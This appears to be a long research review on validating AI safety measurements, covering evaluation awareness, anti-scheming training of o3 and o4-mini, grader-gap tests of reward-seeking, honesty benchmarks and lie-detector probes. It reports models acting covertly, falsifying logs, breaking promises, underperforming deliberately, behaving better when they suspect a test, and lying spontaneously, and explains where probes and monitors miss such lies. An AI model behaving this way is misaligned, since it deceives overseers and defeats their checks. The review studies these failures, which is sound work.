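The choice of layer can determine the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' measure differed by up to 30 percentage points between neighbouring layers. They recommend reporting either the highest value across layers or the average. The average is safer for measuring a gain, because the highest of many noisy values is likely to be too high, and the layer where it occurs may differ between the two models. Reporting every layer avoids the choice. Zhou repeated the main experiment with seven different boundaries between early and late layers, ranging from 40% of the way through the network to the final block. The interaction was positive in all five model families each time.

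The choice of word also matters, and researchers often make it without noticing. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is active at many words, and researchers usually measure its effect where it is most active. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders on the same model from the same starting point, with small differences in the training settings. A given feature was most active at the same word in any two of them only 13.9% of the time. That is four times the rate expected by chance, but most comparisons between autoencoders still measured the feature at different words.

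This created apparent disagreements between the autoencoders. For Gemma-2-2B, differences between autoencoders in how much particular features mattered accounted for 7.6% of the variance when each was measured at its own preferred word. When Noël measured all six at the same words, the share fell to zero. For Gemma-3-1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. More text made the problem worse because there were more words on which the autoencoders could differ.

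The same error could easily appear when comparing a model before and after training. If each version is measured where its own features are most active, training may seem to have changed how much a feature matters when it has only changed where the measurement is taken. Fixing the words in advance and using them for both versions prevents this. When the two models write different text, they share no later words to compare, so the simplest solution is to run both on the same fixed text. Zhou measured at the first word on which the two models disagreed, where all the preceding text was identical. The interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements, so even a sensible rule for choosing the word can nearly double the measured effect.

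## When good behaviour depends on recognising a test or a grader

Suppose an AI agent has to report a factory's emissions, and one reading is above the legal limit. If the agent reports the reading honestly, it gets the same test score whether it is following the rule against deception that its developers trained it to follow, or has noticed that the scenario looks staged and worked out that the examiners want honesty.

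The intended evidence channel here is the request together with the model's values or rules, and the rival channel is any clue about testing or grading. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. *Reward-seeking* is a tendency to do what the model expects its grader to reward, where the grader can be a reward model, a test's scoring program or a monitor. Input ablation is hard to apply because researchers cannot remove every sign of testing and still have a test. They instead change what the model writes about the test or believes about the grader, and measure how its behaviour changes.

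### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of training against *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and counted covert actions as a proxy for scheming. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

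The training taught the models to read and reason about written rules before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and tell the model to report violations. If the model can't comply, the rules tell it to refuse openly and raise the problem. The training situations were narrow, and all involved an incentive to break rules secretly. The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments that different researchers had built independently. The behaviours tested included sabotage, cheating on tasks and deliberate underperformance.

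Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives these rates from before and after training:

| Model | Covert actions | Responses whose reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% → 0.3% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by about 97% in both models, but both also became more likely to remark that they were being tested. To see whether these remarks affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed the remarks and less often when they added some. Stated awareness is therefore a mediator, in the sense of the previous section, and some of the training's effect may be indirect, through it. The edits alone don't show how much, because that also depends on how often the model makes such remarks.

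OpenAI also tested the training on conversations representative of real use, including cases where a model claims to have finished a task it has not finished. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, only a 55% drop. OpenAI warns that the two measurements are not directly comparable because they use different methods, and suggests evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement. The training may also have generalised less well to this everyday kind of deception.

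### An upper limit for stated awareness

The published rates are enough to calculate a rough upper limit on how much of the gain came from stated awareness. The study does not include this calculation.

Even if every response in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would have been covert without the remark, removing those remarks would raise its rate of covert action to 0.4% + 4.5% = 4.9%, still 8.1 points below the original model's 13%. Removing the original model's remarks as well would, if anything, raise the 13%, since the edits showed that such remarks reduce covert action.

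| Model | Fall in covert actions | Most that stated awareness could explain | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.6 points | 4.5 points | 36% |
| o4-mini | 8.4 points | 5.5 points | 65% |

The true contribution is probably much smaller. If, without the remarks, the trained o3 would have acted covertly in 13% of those responses, as the original model did overall, the remarks prevented only about 0.6 percentage points of covert action. The figure could be higher if the remarks tend to appear in the scenarios with the strongest temptation.

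The limit holds only if both rates cover the same responses, which is uncertain. Apollo Research gives the covert-action rates for "our test environments" and the awareness rates for "all evaluations that we tested". If the second set is larger and includes tests with little opportunity for covert action, the model may have mentioned testing in more than 4.5% of the responses behind the covert-action rates, in which case the limit would be too low.

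The count may also miss some remarks. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI describes how o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms.

### Recognition that the model does not state

A model can recognise a test and act on it without writing anything about it. The limit doesn't cover such cases, which may be common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the institute asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Opus 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted in 11.0% of the tests, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%.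 Asking can put the idea into the model's reasoning, so 45.5% is not the rate at which Opus 4.6 recognised tests while working. But a model that mentions testing less often is not necessarily worse at recognising tests.

The history of o3 raises the same problem. During one stretch of capabilities-only training, before any safety training, the share of its responses to alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. If the anti-scheming model had mentioned tests that often, the upper limit would have exceeded the 12.6-point gain and ruled nothing out. The released o3 mentioned them only 2.3% of the time. If these figures are comparable, later training made the model either recognise tests less often or stop saying so.

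OpenAI encountered this ambiguity in a test called Log Falsification, in which an agent can falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that stretch of training and release, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning, and OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell which. By the same arithmetic, stated reasoning about grading or oversight could account for at most 2.7 points of the 94.5-point drop in misconduct, but unstated reasoning could account for more.

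Thinking about graders doesn't always improve behaviour. In another test, a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment. Between the same two versions of o3, reasoning about grading or oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

Controlled experiments confirm that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detectable remark about testing. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless coding style more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then resampled the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. The difference in how often the models used the style was still 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

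Current methods for reading a model's internal activations cannot yet reliably detect when it recognises a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. They used the symbol to identify which prompts the model had recognised. They then tried to detect this recognition from activations before the symbol appeared, using probes and two other families of methods, but none consistently did better than chance.

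### Does a remark about testing change the answer?

The edits to o3's reasoning suggest that it does. In 2026, two groups studied the question in open-weight models and reached different conclusions.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, and the UK AI Security Institute found that models' remarks about being tested inflate safety scores. According to the summary in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, models mentioned testing in about 3% to 6% of responses, and in those responses they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. The two organisations' evidence that the remarks cause refusals comes from one model, Kimi K2.5, on one set of risky requests, Fortress.

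Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff tested eight open-weight reasoning models on four benchmarks covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a remark about testing into the model's reasoning, or removed one, and let the model continue. As a control, they inserted remarks about the model's own thinking that were unrelated to testing. Donnelly and colleagues describe the effects on the answers as small at most.

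The remark about testing made models 11.3 points more likely to avoid taking a side on political questions when it came at the very start of the reasoning, but it had almost no effect when it came a third of the way through. By then the model may already have settled on an answer.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Even if the remarks cause the whole difference that Goodfire and the institute observed, they would raise the overall refusal rate by at most 6% × 18 points, or about 1.1 points. The effect could therefore be large in the few responses that mention a test but barely change a benchmark score. It would matter more when comparing two versions of a model that make such remarks at different rates.

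Some of the 3-to-18-point difference may also come from the prompts, because a blatantly harmful request is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused. *Tracing eval awareness* controls for this by comparing responses to the same Fortress question. In OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training, the difference in refusals varied widely between checkpoints. It seemed to grow during reinforcement learning but showed no clear trend during supervised fine-tuning.

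Knecht and colleagues found small effects, but their models rarely behaved badly on the safety and alignment benchmarks to begin with, so a remark about testing could improve their behaviour only slightly. The remarks were also difficult to remove because the models often wrote new ones. The o3 study used scenarios that tempted the model to deceive, so it had more room to detect an effect.

### Why the measurements disagree

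A model's remarks about being tested don't all mean the same thing. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks that the user is testing the model's boundaries. For Qwen3-32B on Fortress, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with remarks about ability. An experiment that mixes the two kinds could find almost no average effect, even if each strongly influences the answer.

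Recognising a test can also give a model a reason to comply, because a fictional request harms nobody. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, raised and lowered an internal signal of test awareness in three open models. Raising the signal made the models carry out more of the harmful tasks that had obviously fictional details. On harmful tasks with realistic details, the effect varied by model, and lowering the signal doubled the number that Qwen3 carried out.

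Even telling models plainly that they are being graded, or that the situation is real, has confusing effects. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. Average compliance was 18.0% with no introduction. It fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If models were safer only because they suspected a test, telling them that the situation was real should have made them less safe.

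In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used probes on the internals of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in every model. But the probe's score for a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model would mention a test.

That figure overstates the mismatch, because a high correlation is impossible when so few responses contain remarks stating awareness. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained none. Even if the probe had ranked every response with a remark above every response without one, the correlation would have been only about 0.4 for the model that made the most remarks. The comparison with chance is more convincing, because in four of the six models, randomly chosen internal directions reached a higher peak correlation than the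 probe did.

The probe may also have detected something other than recognition of a test, such as the format of benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues found that models asked to identify tests often relied on format. The best of 37 models scored an AUC of 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. On prompts where format and purpose varied independently, the best score was 0.622, and some models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts scored close to chance.

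The November study best explains the disagreement about refusals. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified individual neurons whose activity differed where a model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate of such mentions ranged from 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks, and suppressing these neurons cut it to at most 1.4%. Suppressing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

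In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals also fell, even in responses that contained no remark about testing. The remarks explained only 4% to 10% of that fall. About half came from losing the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. When Feng and colleagues preserved this contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned and the remarks stayed rare.

So some of the same neurons promote both refusals and remarks about testing. This would explain why Goodfire and the institute found more refusals in responses with such remarks, while Knecht and colleagues found that editing the remarks changes little. The shared neurons are a hidden common cause of the kind that complicates mediation analysis. The neuron-level figures come from one model and concern refusals, so they don't overturn the o3 result, where editing the text did change covert behaviour.

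The shared neurons also weaken a common kind of evidence about newer models. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research discusses an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. We would expect this if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. But the suppression may also have weakened the model's good behaviour directly, as it did with refusals in QwQ-32B.

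### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is harder to detect than stated awareness, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) change an already trained model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The random-reward experiments instead changed the rewards during training.

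They make two copies of the model and train each on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents imply that the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no conduct to imitate. The measure is:

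*grader gap* = *rate of a behaviour when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't* − *rate when the developer wants it and the grader doesn't*

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and zero for one that ignores both.

If the documents say only that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code, and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Teaching the model this one belief would not be enough to tell which. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials with models they had trained to please a particular party. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain coding style and reasoned that the leadership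 must endorse the law. Stating in the documents that the other party wants the opposite blocks this inference.

The reversed copy helps control for a separate effect. Documents about a behaviour can make it more or less common, regardless of who they say wants it. Both copies are trained on documents about the same behaviours and parties, so subtracting one copy's result from the other's cancels much of this effect.

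The researchers use documents because models can be suspicious of preferences stated in a prompt. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

### A promise that depends on the grader

The most striking result comes from a coding test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the task without the tool. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

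| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise less often than the checkpoint had before reading any documents, perhaps because the documents brought honesty to mind. Without the second copy, researchers would have seen only that a model became more honest after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and they might have concluded that it was defying the grader.

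The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, and learning that the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed that rate. Learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this drop would report a large gain in honesty. The gap also widened in Log Falsification, so the result is not specific to promises.

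Tests of coding style, such as the choice of quotation marks, showed a similar trend. Across four checkpoints, and on average over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When two of these other parties conflicted, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents told them. The increase in siding with the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

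The researchers also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other tests, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader, which Højmark and colleagues attribute to weak training. Its gap had still moved towards users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b, so the change in a gap may be more reliable than its sign.

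Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which allowed a more independent check. On one feature of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding gaps were 15 and 2 points.

One alternative explanation is that later checkpoints remember or believe the documents about graders more readily. Højmark and colleagues examined several such explanations, including better learning from the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none explained the trend. But the model's recall was low in some tests, and in one published example the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preferred quotation marks but not the leadership's. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers did not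 measure.

All the o3 results come from a single training run, before the model had any safety training. They don't show whether the released o3 seeks reward, or whether the anti-scheming training made it more or less likely to do so. Measuring the grader gap before and after that training would test its effect directly. Unlike counting the model's remarks about graders, this could detect dependence on the grader even if the model never mentioned one.

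## Whether honesty measures track what the model believes

An honest statement matches what the model believes, so the intended evidence for honesty is the model's own belief. Researchers can't delete or edit that belief the way they can a document that an assistant answers from, because no passage in the prompt contains it.

Researchers have to establish the belief in some other way, such as asking about it in a neutral setting, training a known belief into the model, or reading the model's internal activations. The blind baseline changes too. Researchers give the task to an outsider, such as a text classifier or another language model, instead of hiding evidence from the model. The outsider receives the same question but has no access to the first model's internal states. If it does just as well, a high score is no evidence that the measure tracks the model's beliefs.

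### Accuracy and honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates two properties that many tests treat as one. *Accuracy* means the model's belief matches the facts, and *honesty* means its statement matches its belief. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is honest but inaccurate. Tests such as TruthfulQA compare the statement with the facts, so a model can score higher on them by learning more facts, without becoming more honest.

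MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. Give the model a "pressure prompt" with a reason to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement.
2. Ask about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, ask two indirect questions as well. If the answers are inconsistent, record that the model has no belief.
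3. Have a second model extract the answer from each response. A program then compares the pressured statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

The leading models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% of examples (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

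The second correlation may overstate the problem with larger models. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and it counts evasive answers and missing beliefs as "no lie". A weak model with few stable beliefs therefore has fewer chances to lie. The same rule can distort a gain:

| Invented example | Lies | States its belief | Evades | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
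| After training | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The score rises by 20 points, but the model states its belief no more often than before. Evasion may well be better than lying, but a developer should report evasion separately.

Developers also need to repeat the neutral questions after training. If training makes the model give the false answer under neutral questioning too, the number of lies falls because the measured belief has changed. For the same reason, MASK can't detect a lie that a model tells in every setting, and would record that model as honest but mistaken.

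### Predicting errors from the question alone

An honest assistant should also admit when it doesn't know something. To test whether models have this kind of self-knowledge, researchers train a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state, just before it answers, whether the answer will be wrong. This is called *hallucination prediction*. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, showed that such a classifier can do well by recognising hard questions.

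For example, if a model is good at science and bad at history, the classifier can predict an error whenever the question is about history. It can also use the type of question, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Neither cue shows whether the model knows the particular fact.

To measure how much these cues contribute, Seo and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the errors of Llama-3-8B from the question alone. Its input came from sBERT, a text-encoding model with only 22.7 million parameters, which can represent the topic and form of a question but stores few facts. They call this classifier's score the *approximate question-side effect*, and subtract it from the score of the classifier that reads Llama's internal state:

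*model-side remainder* = *AUC from Llama's state* − *AUC from the question alone*

On the six original datasets, the question alone gave an AUC of 0.67 to 0.83. Seo and colleagues also made stricter versions of some datasets by removing yes-or-no questions or making sure no topic appeared in both the training and test data.

| Dataset | Llama's state | Question alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
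| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no questions | 0.757 | 0.641 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka, new topics as well | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, no yes-or-no questions | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

On the original ParaRel, the question alone accounts for 84% of the classifier's improvement over chance. When the test topics are new, the overall score drops, and the question's share of the improvement drops to 37%.

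The remainder is only a rough estimate of self-knowledge. The subtraction assumes that information about the question and information about the model contribute separate amounts that add up to the total AUC. AUC gains don't add up like this, since going from 0.83 to 0.89 may be harder than going from 0.58 to 0.70. And because sBERT is so small, a stronger text model given only the questions might predict more of the errors and leave a smaller remainder.

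In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared each model's own internal states with stronger external predictors of its errors: the internal states of two other language models of similar size, and an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no advantage in predicting errors in mathematics. On factual questions, they were no better than another language model's states for two of the three models.

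But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so signs that one model knows an answer are a good guide to whether another does. When Ashuach and colleagues scored the same classifiers only on questions where the two models differed, those using a model's own states did better than those using the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%. They still had no advantage in mathematics.

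This is good evidence that models have some information about their own factual knowledge that outsiders lack. The 5% figure is less reliable, because on these questions any sign that the outsider will succeed points to the wrong answer. This puts the outsider at a disadvantage, so the advantage of the models could be smaller on ordinary questions.

To find out where a gain comes from, a developer should fit separate question-only classifiers for the model before and after training, because training changes which questions the model gets wrong. If the AUC from internal states rises from 0.75 to 0.82 while the AUC from the question alone rises from 0.68 to 0.75, the model's errors have become easier to predict from the question, and the gain is no evidence of better self-knowledge.

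### Lie detectors that follow instructions

A lie detector is usually a probe trained on internal activations from honest and dishonest responses. It is supposed to detect when a statement conflicts with the model's belief, but it can instead learn any other difference between the two sets of responses. For example, if the dishonest responses all come from prompts that tell the model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise those prompts.

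*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from three models. In half the responses, the model played one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the other half, it answered the same questions correctly as an ordinary assistant.

Most of the probes separated the two halves well, but they could have done so from the prompt alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, the model must compute 7 + 6 and answer in square brackets. The two candidate answers are "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

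The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer with its own prompt | Both answers with the character's prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
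| The reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe beat chance in the last column, and it ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probe in the fourth row almost always ranked the answer that followed instructions higher, even though its training data had removed the prompt as a cue and the character test barely affected it.

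Von Klinski and colleagues' own probe also trained on examples in which the prompt demands a wrong answer, with each answer labelled as true or false. They designed these examples to remove the confounds they were testing for, so the perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The 0.976 score is more informative because the probe had not trained on the characters.

Some cues remain unidentified. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4 was nearly perfect on all three tests of specific confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

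Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the model is openly playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same falsehood either way. A developer who wants to catch only deliberate deception might not want the detector to respond to role-play.

### When truth and obedience have the same labels

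Sometimes the training data make it impossible to tell what a probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and then either an ally or a rival asks for that value. The model earns a reward for telling the ally the truth and the rival the opposite.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with the ally. In all of them, the true value is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe for truth and a probe for "the answer the task calls for" would have identical labels. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. With the rival, the two labels are always opposite, so for any one probe:

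*AUC for truth* + *AUC for the prescribed answer* = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the model's final layer, a probe trained on the ally's conversations had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on the rival's. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

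The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the labels may not explain the whole difference. The prompt also includes the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything we would call a belief.

A related problem affects comparisons before and after training. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different system prompts. AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when he trained a new probe for each prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when he used a single fixed probe. On one prompt the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally's conversations. A developer who trains a new probe for each version of a model could mistake this kind of variation for a change in honesty, so reporting results from a fixed probe as well is safer.

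The choice of training prompt also matters a great deal in less artificial settings. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. On one part of MASK, the standard wording gave an AUC of 0.374, compared with 0.697 for wording about lying under pressure. They picked the better wording after seeing the results, so 0.697 is an upper estimate.

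### Lies that nobody asked for

A lie detector's overall score can hide its failure on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the lies in the test came from prompts that told the model to deceive. Among the spontaneous lies, which the models told without any such instruction, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's and 2% of the larger model's.

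The arithmetic shows how both results can be true. When every lie is compared with the same set of truthful responses, the overall AUC is an average weighted by how common each kind of lie is:

*overall AUC* = *share spontaneous* × *AUC for spontaneous* + *share instructed* × *AUC for instructed*

For the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 lies (4.2%) were spontaneous. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and no better than chance on spontaneous ones would score 0.042 × 0.5 + 0.958 × 1 = 0.98.

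Spontaneous lies may also come from unusual scenarios, so Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues compared each lie with a truthful response to the same prompt. The detector scored the lie as more suspicious in 53% to 72% of pairs for spontaneous lies and 90% to 100% for instructed ones. They caution that many of the missed lies rely on subtle omissions or euphemisms, and that some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response does. Some of the detector's apparent misses may therefore be responses mislabeled as lies.

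*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) suggests that training data also contribute to probes' failures. Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred almost perfectly to instructed deception, but transfer in the other direction was weaker.

The July study also shows how a judge's instructions can change the size of a measured effect. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues used their detectors to label data for preference training. With a detector set to catch only 70% of lies, the training made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more deceptive. They measured the change on 200 prompts, using the same judge model with two sets of instructions. The second set also counted partial disclosures and deflections.

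| Judge's instructions | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 23.5% | 57.5% | +34.0 |
| Stricter | 30.0% | 74.0% | +44.0 |

The two judges disagreed on 33 of the trained model's responses, and a person who did not know either verdict agreed with the stricter judge on 28 of them. Training had made the model's deception more evasive as well as more common, so the simple judge missed more of it afterwards. The same error could make honesty training look successful when it has only taught a model to mislead more subtly.

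### Probes trained on more varied lies

The best evidence for lie detectors comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), which trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In the training data, a lie is a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation, or in some cases a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on any one model's beliefs.

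In much of the dataset, lying is not tied to particular words. The researchers followed honest and dishonest answers with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and included both "Yes" and "No" as replies. "No" is therefore a lie after an honest answer and the truth after a dishonest one.

They then tested the probes on lies that no one could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, two models both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one was trained to have it, so only that model is lying. With the reasoning removed from the transcripts, a monitor that reads only the text can do no better than chance. The probe's AUC was 0.995.

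In another test, the researchers took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pressured it to choose a different answer. The more powerful probes detected the resulting lies well in all but the smallest models. The probes also detected false answers about politically sensitive topics from models developed in China, with AUCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

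These results counter the objection that lie detectors respond only to the text or the instructions. They are less reassuring about the subtle lies that the July detector missed, because the filtering that made the labels more reliable also removed borderline cases. For the political questions, the researchers kept only answers that a judge scored as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. For the hidden goals, they kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged.

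A simple baseline also did about as well as a trained probe on models with hidden goals. The researchers measured how likely each model was to admit to lying if asked. Across eight models, this gave a median AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics to 0.997 for one trained to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs.

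The Bird Labs model pursues its goal only when the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of the goal to those customers as lies, but 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model behaves as a different character with free users, one that does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, a probe can be accurate about the character that is active during a test and miss a goal that appears only in another setting.

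### Putting internal states into words

Probes give a score for one property at a time. Another approach uses a language model, called a *verbaliser*, to describe the internal states of a second model, the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two ways of doing this:

- *Patchscopes* copies the target's activations at one word into the verbaliser while it processes an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and lets it complete the sentence. This is a use of activation patching.
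- *Latent interpretation tuning* inserts the activations for every word in the target's input. It also fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about them.

A common test is to give the target some text about, say, the United States, and ask the verbaliser for the country's currency. If the verbaliser outputs "dollar", it may have found this fact in the target's activations. Or it may have worked out from the activations that the text was about the United States and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

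Li and colleagues ran a blind comparison in which the verbaliser received the target's input text instead of its activations. The table gives average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

| Model | Latent interpretation tuning | Patchscopes | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better than answering from the input text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct that text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the tuned verbaliser's on most of the tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the input.

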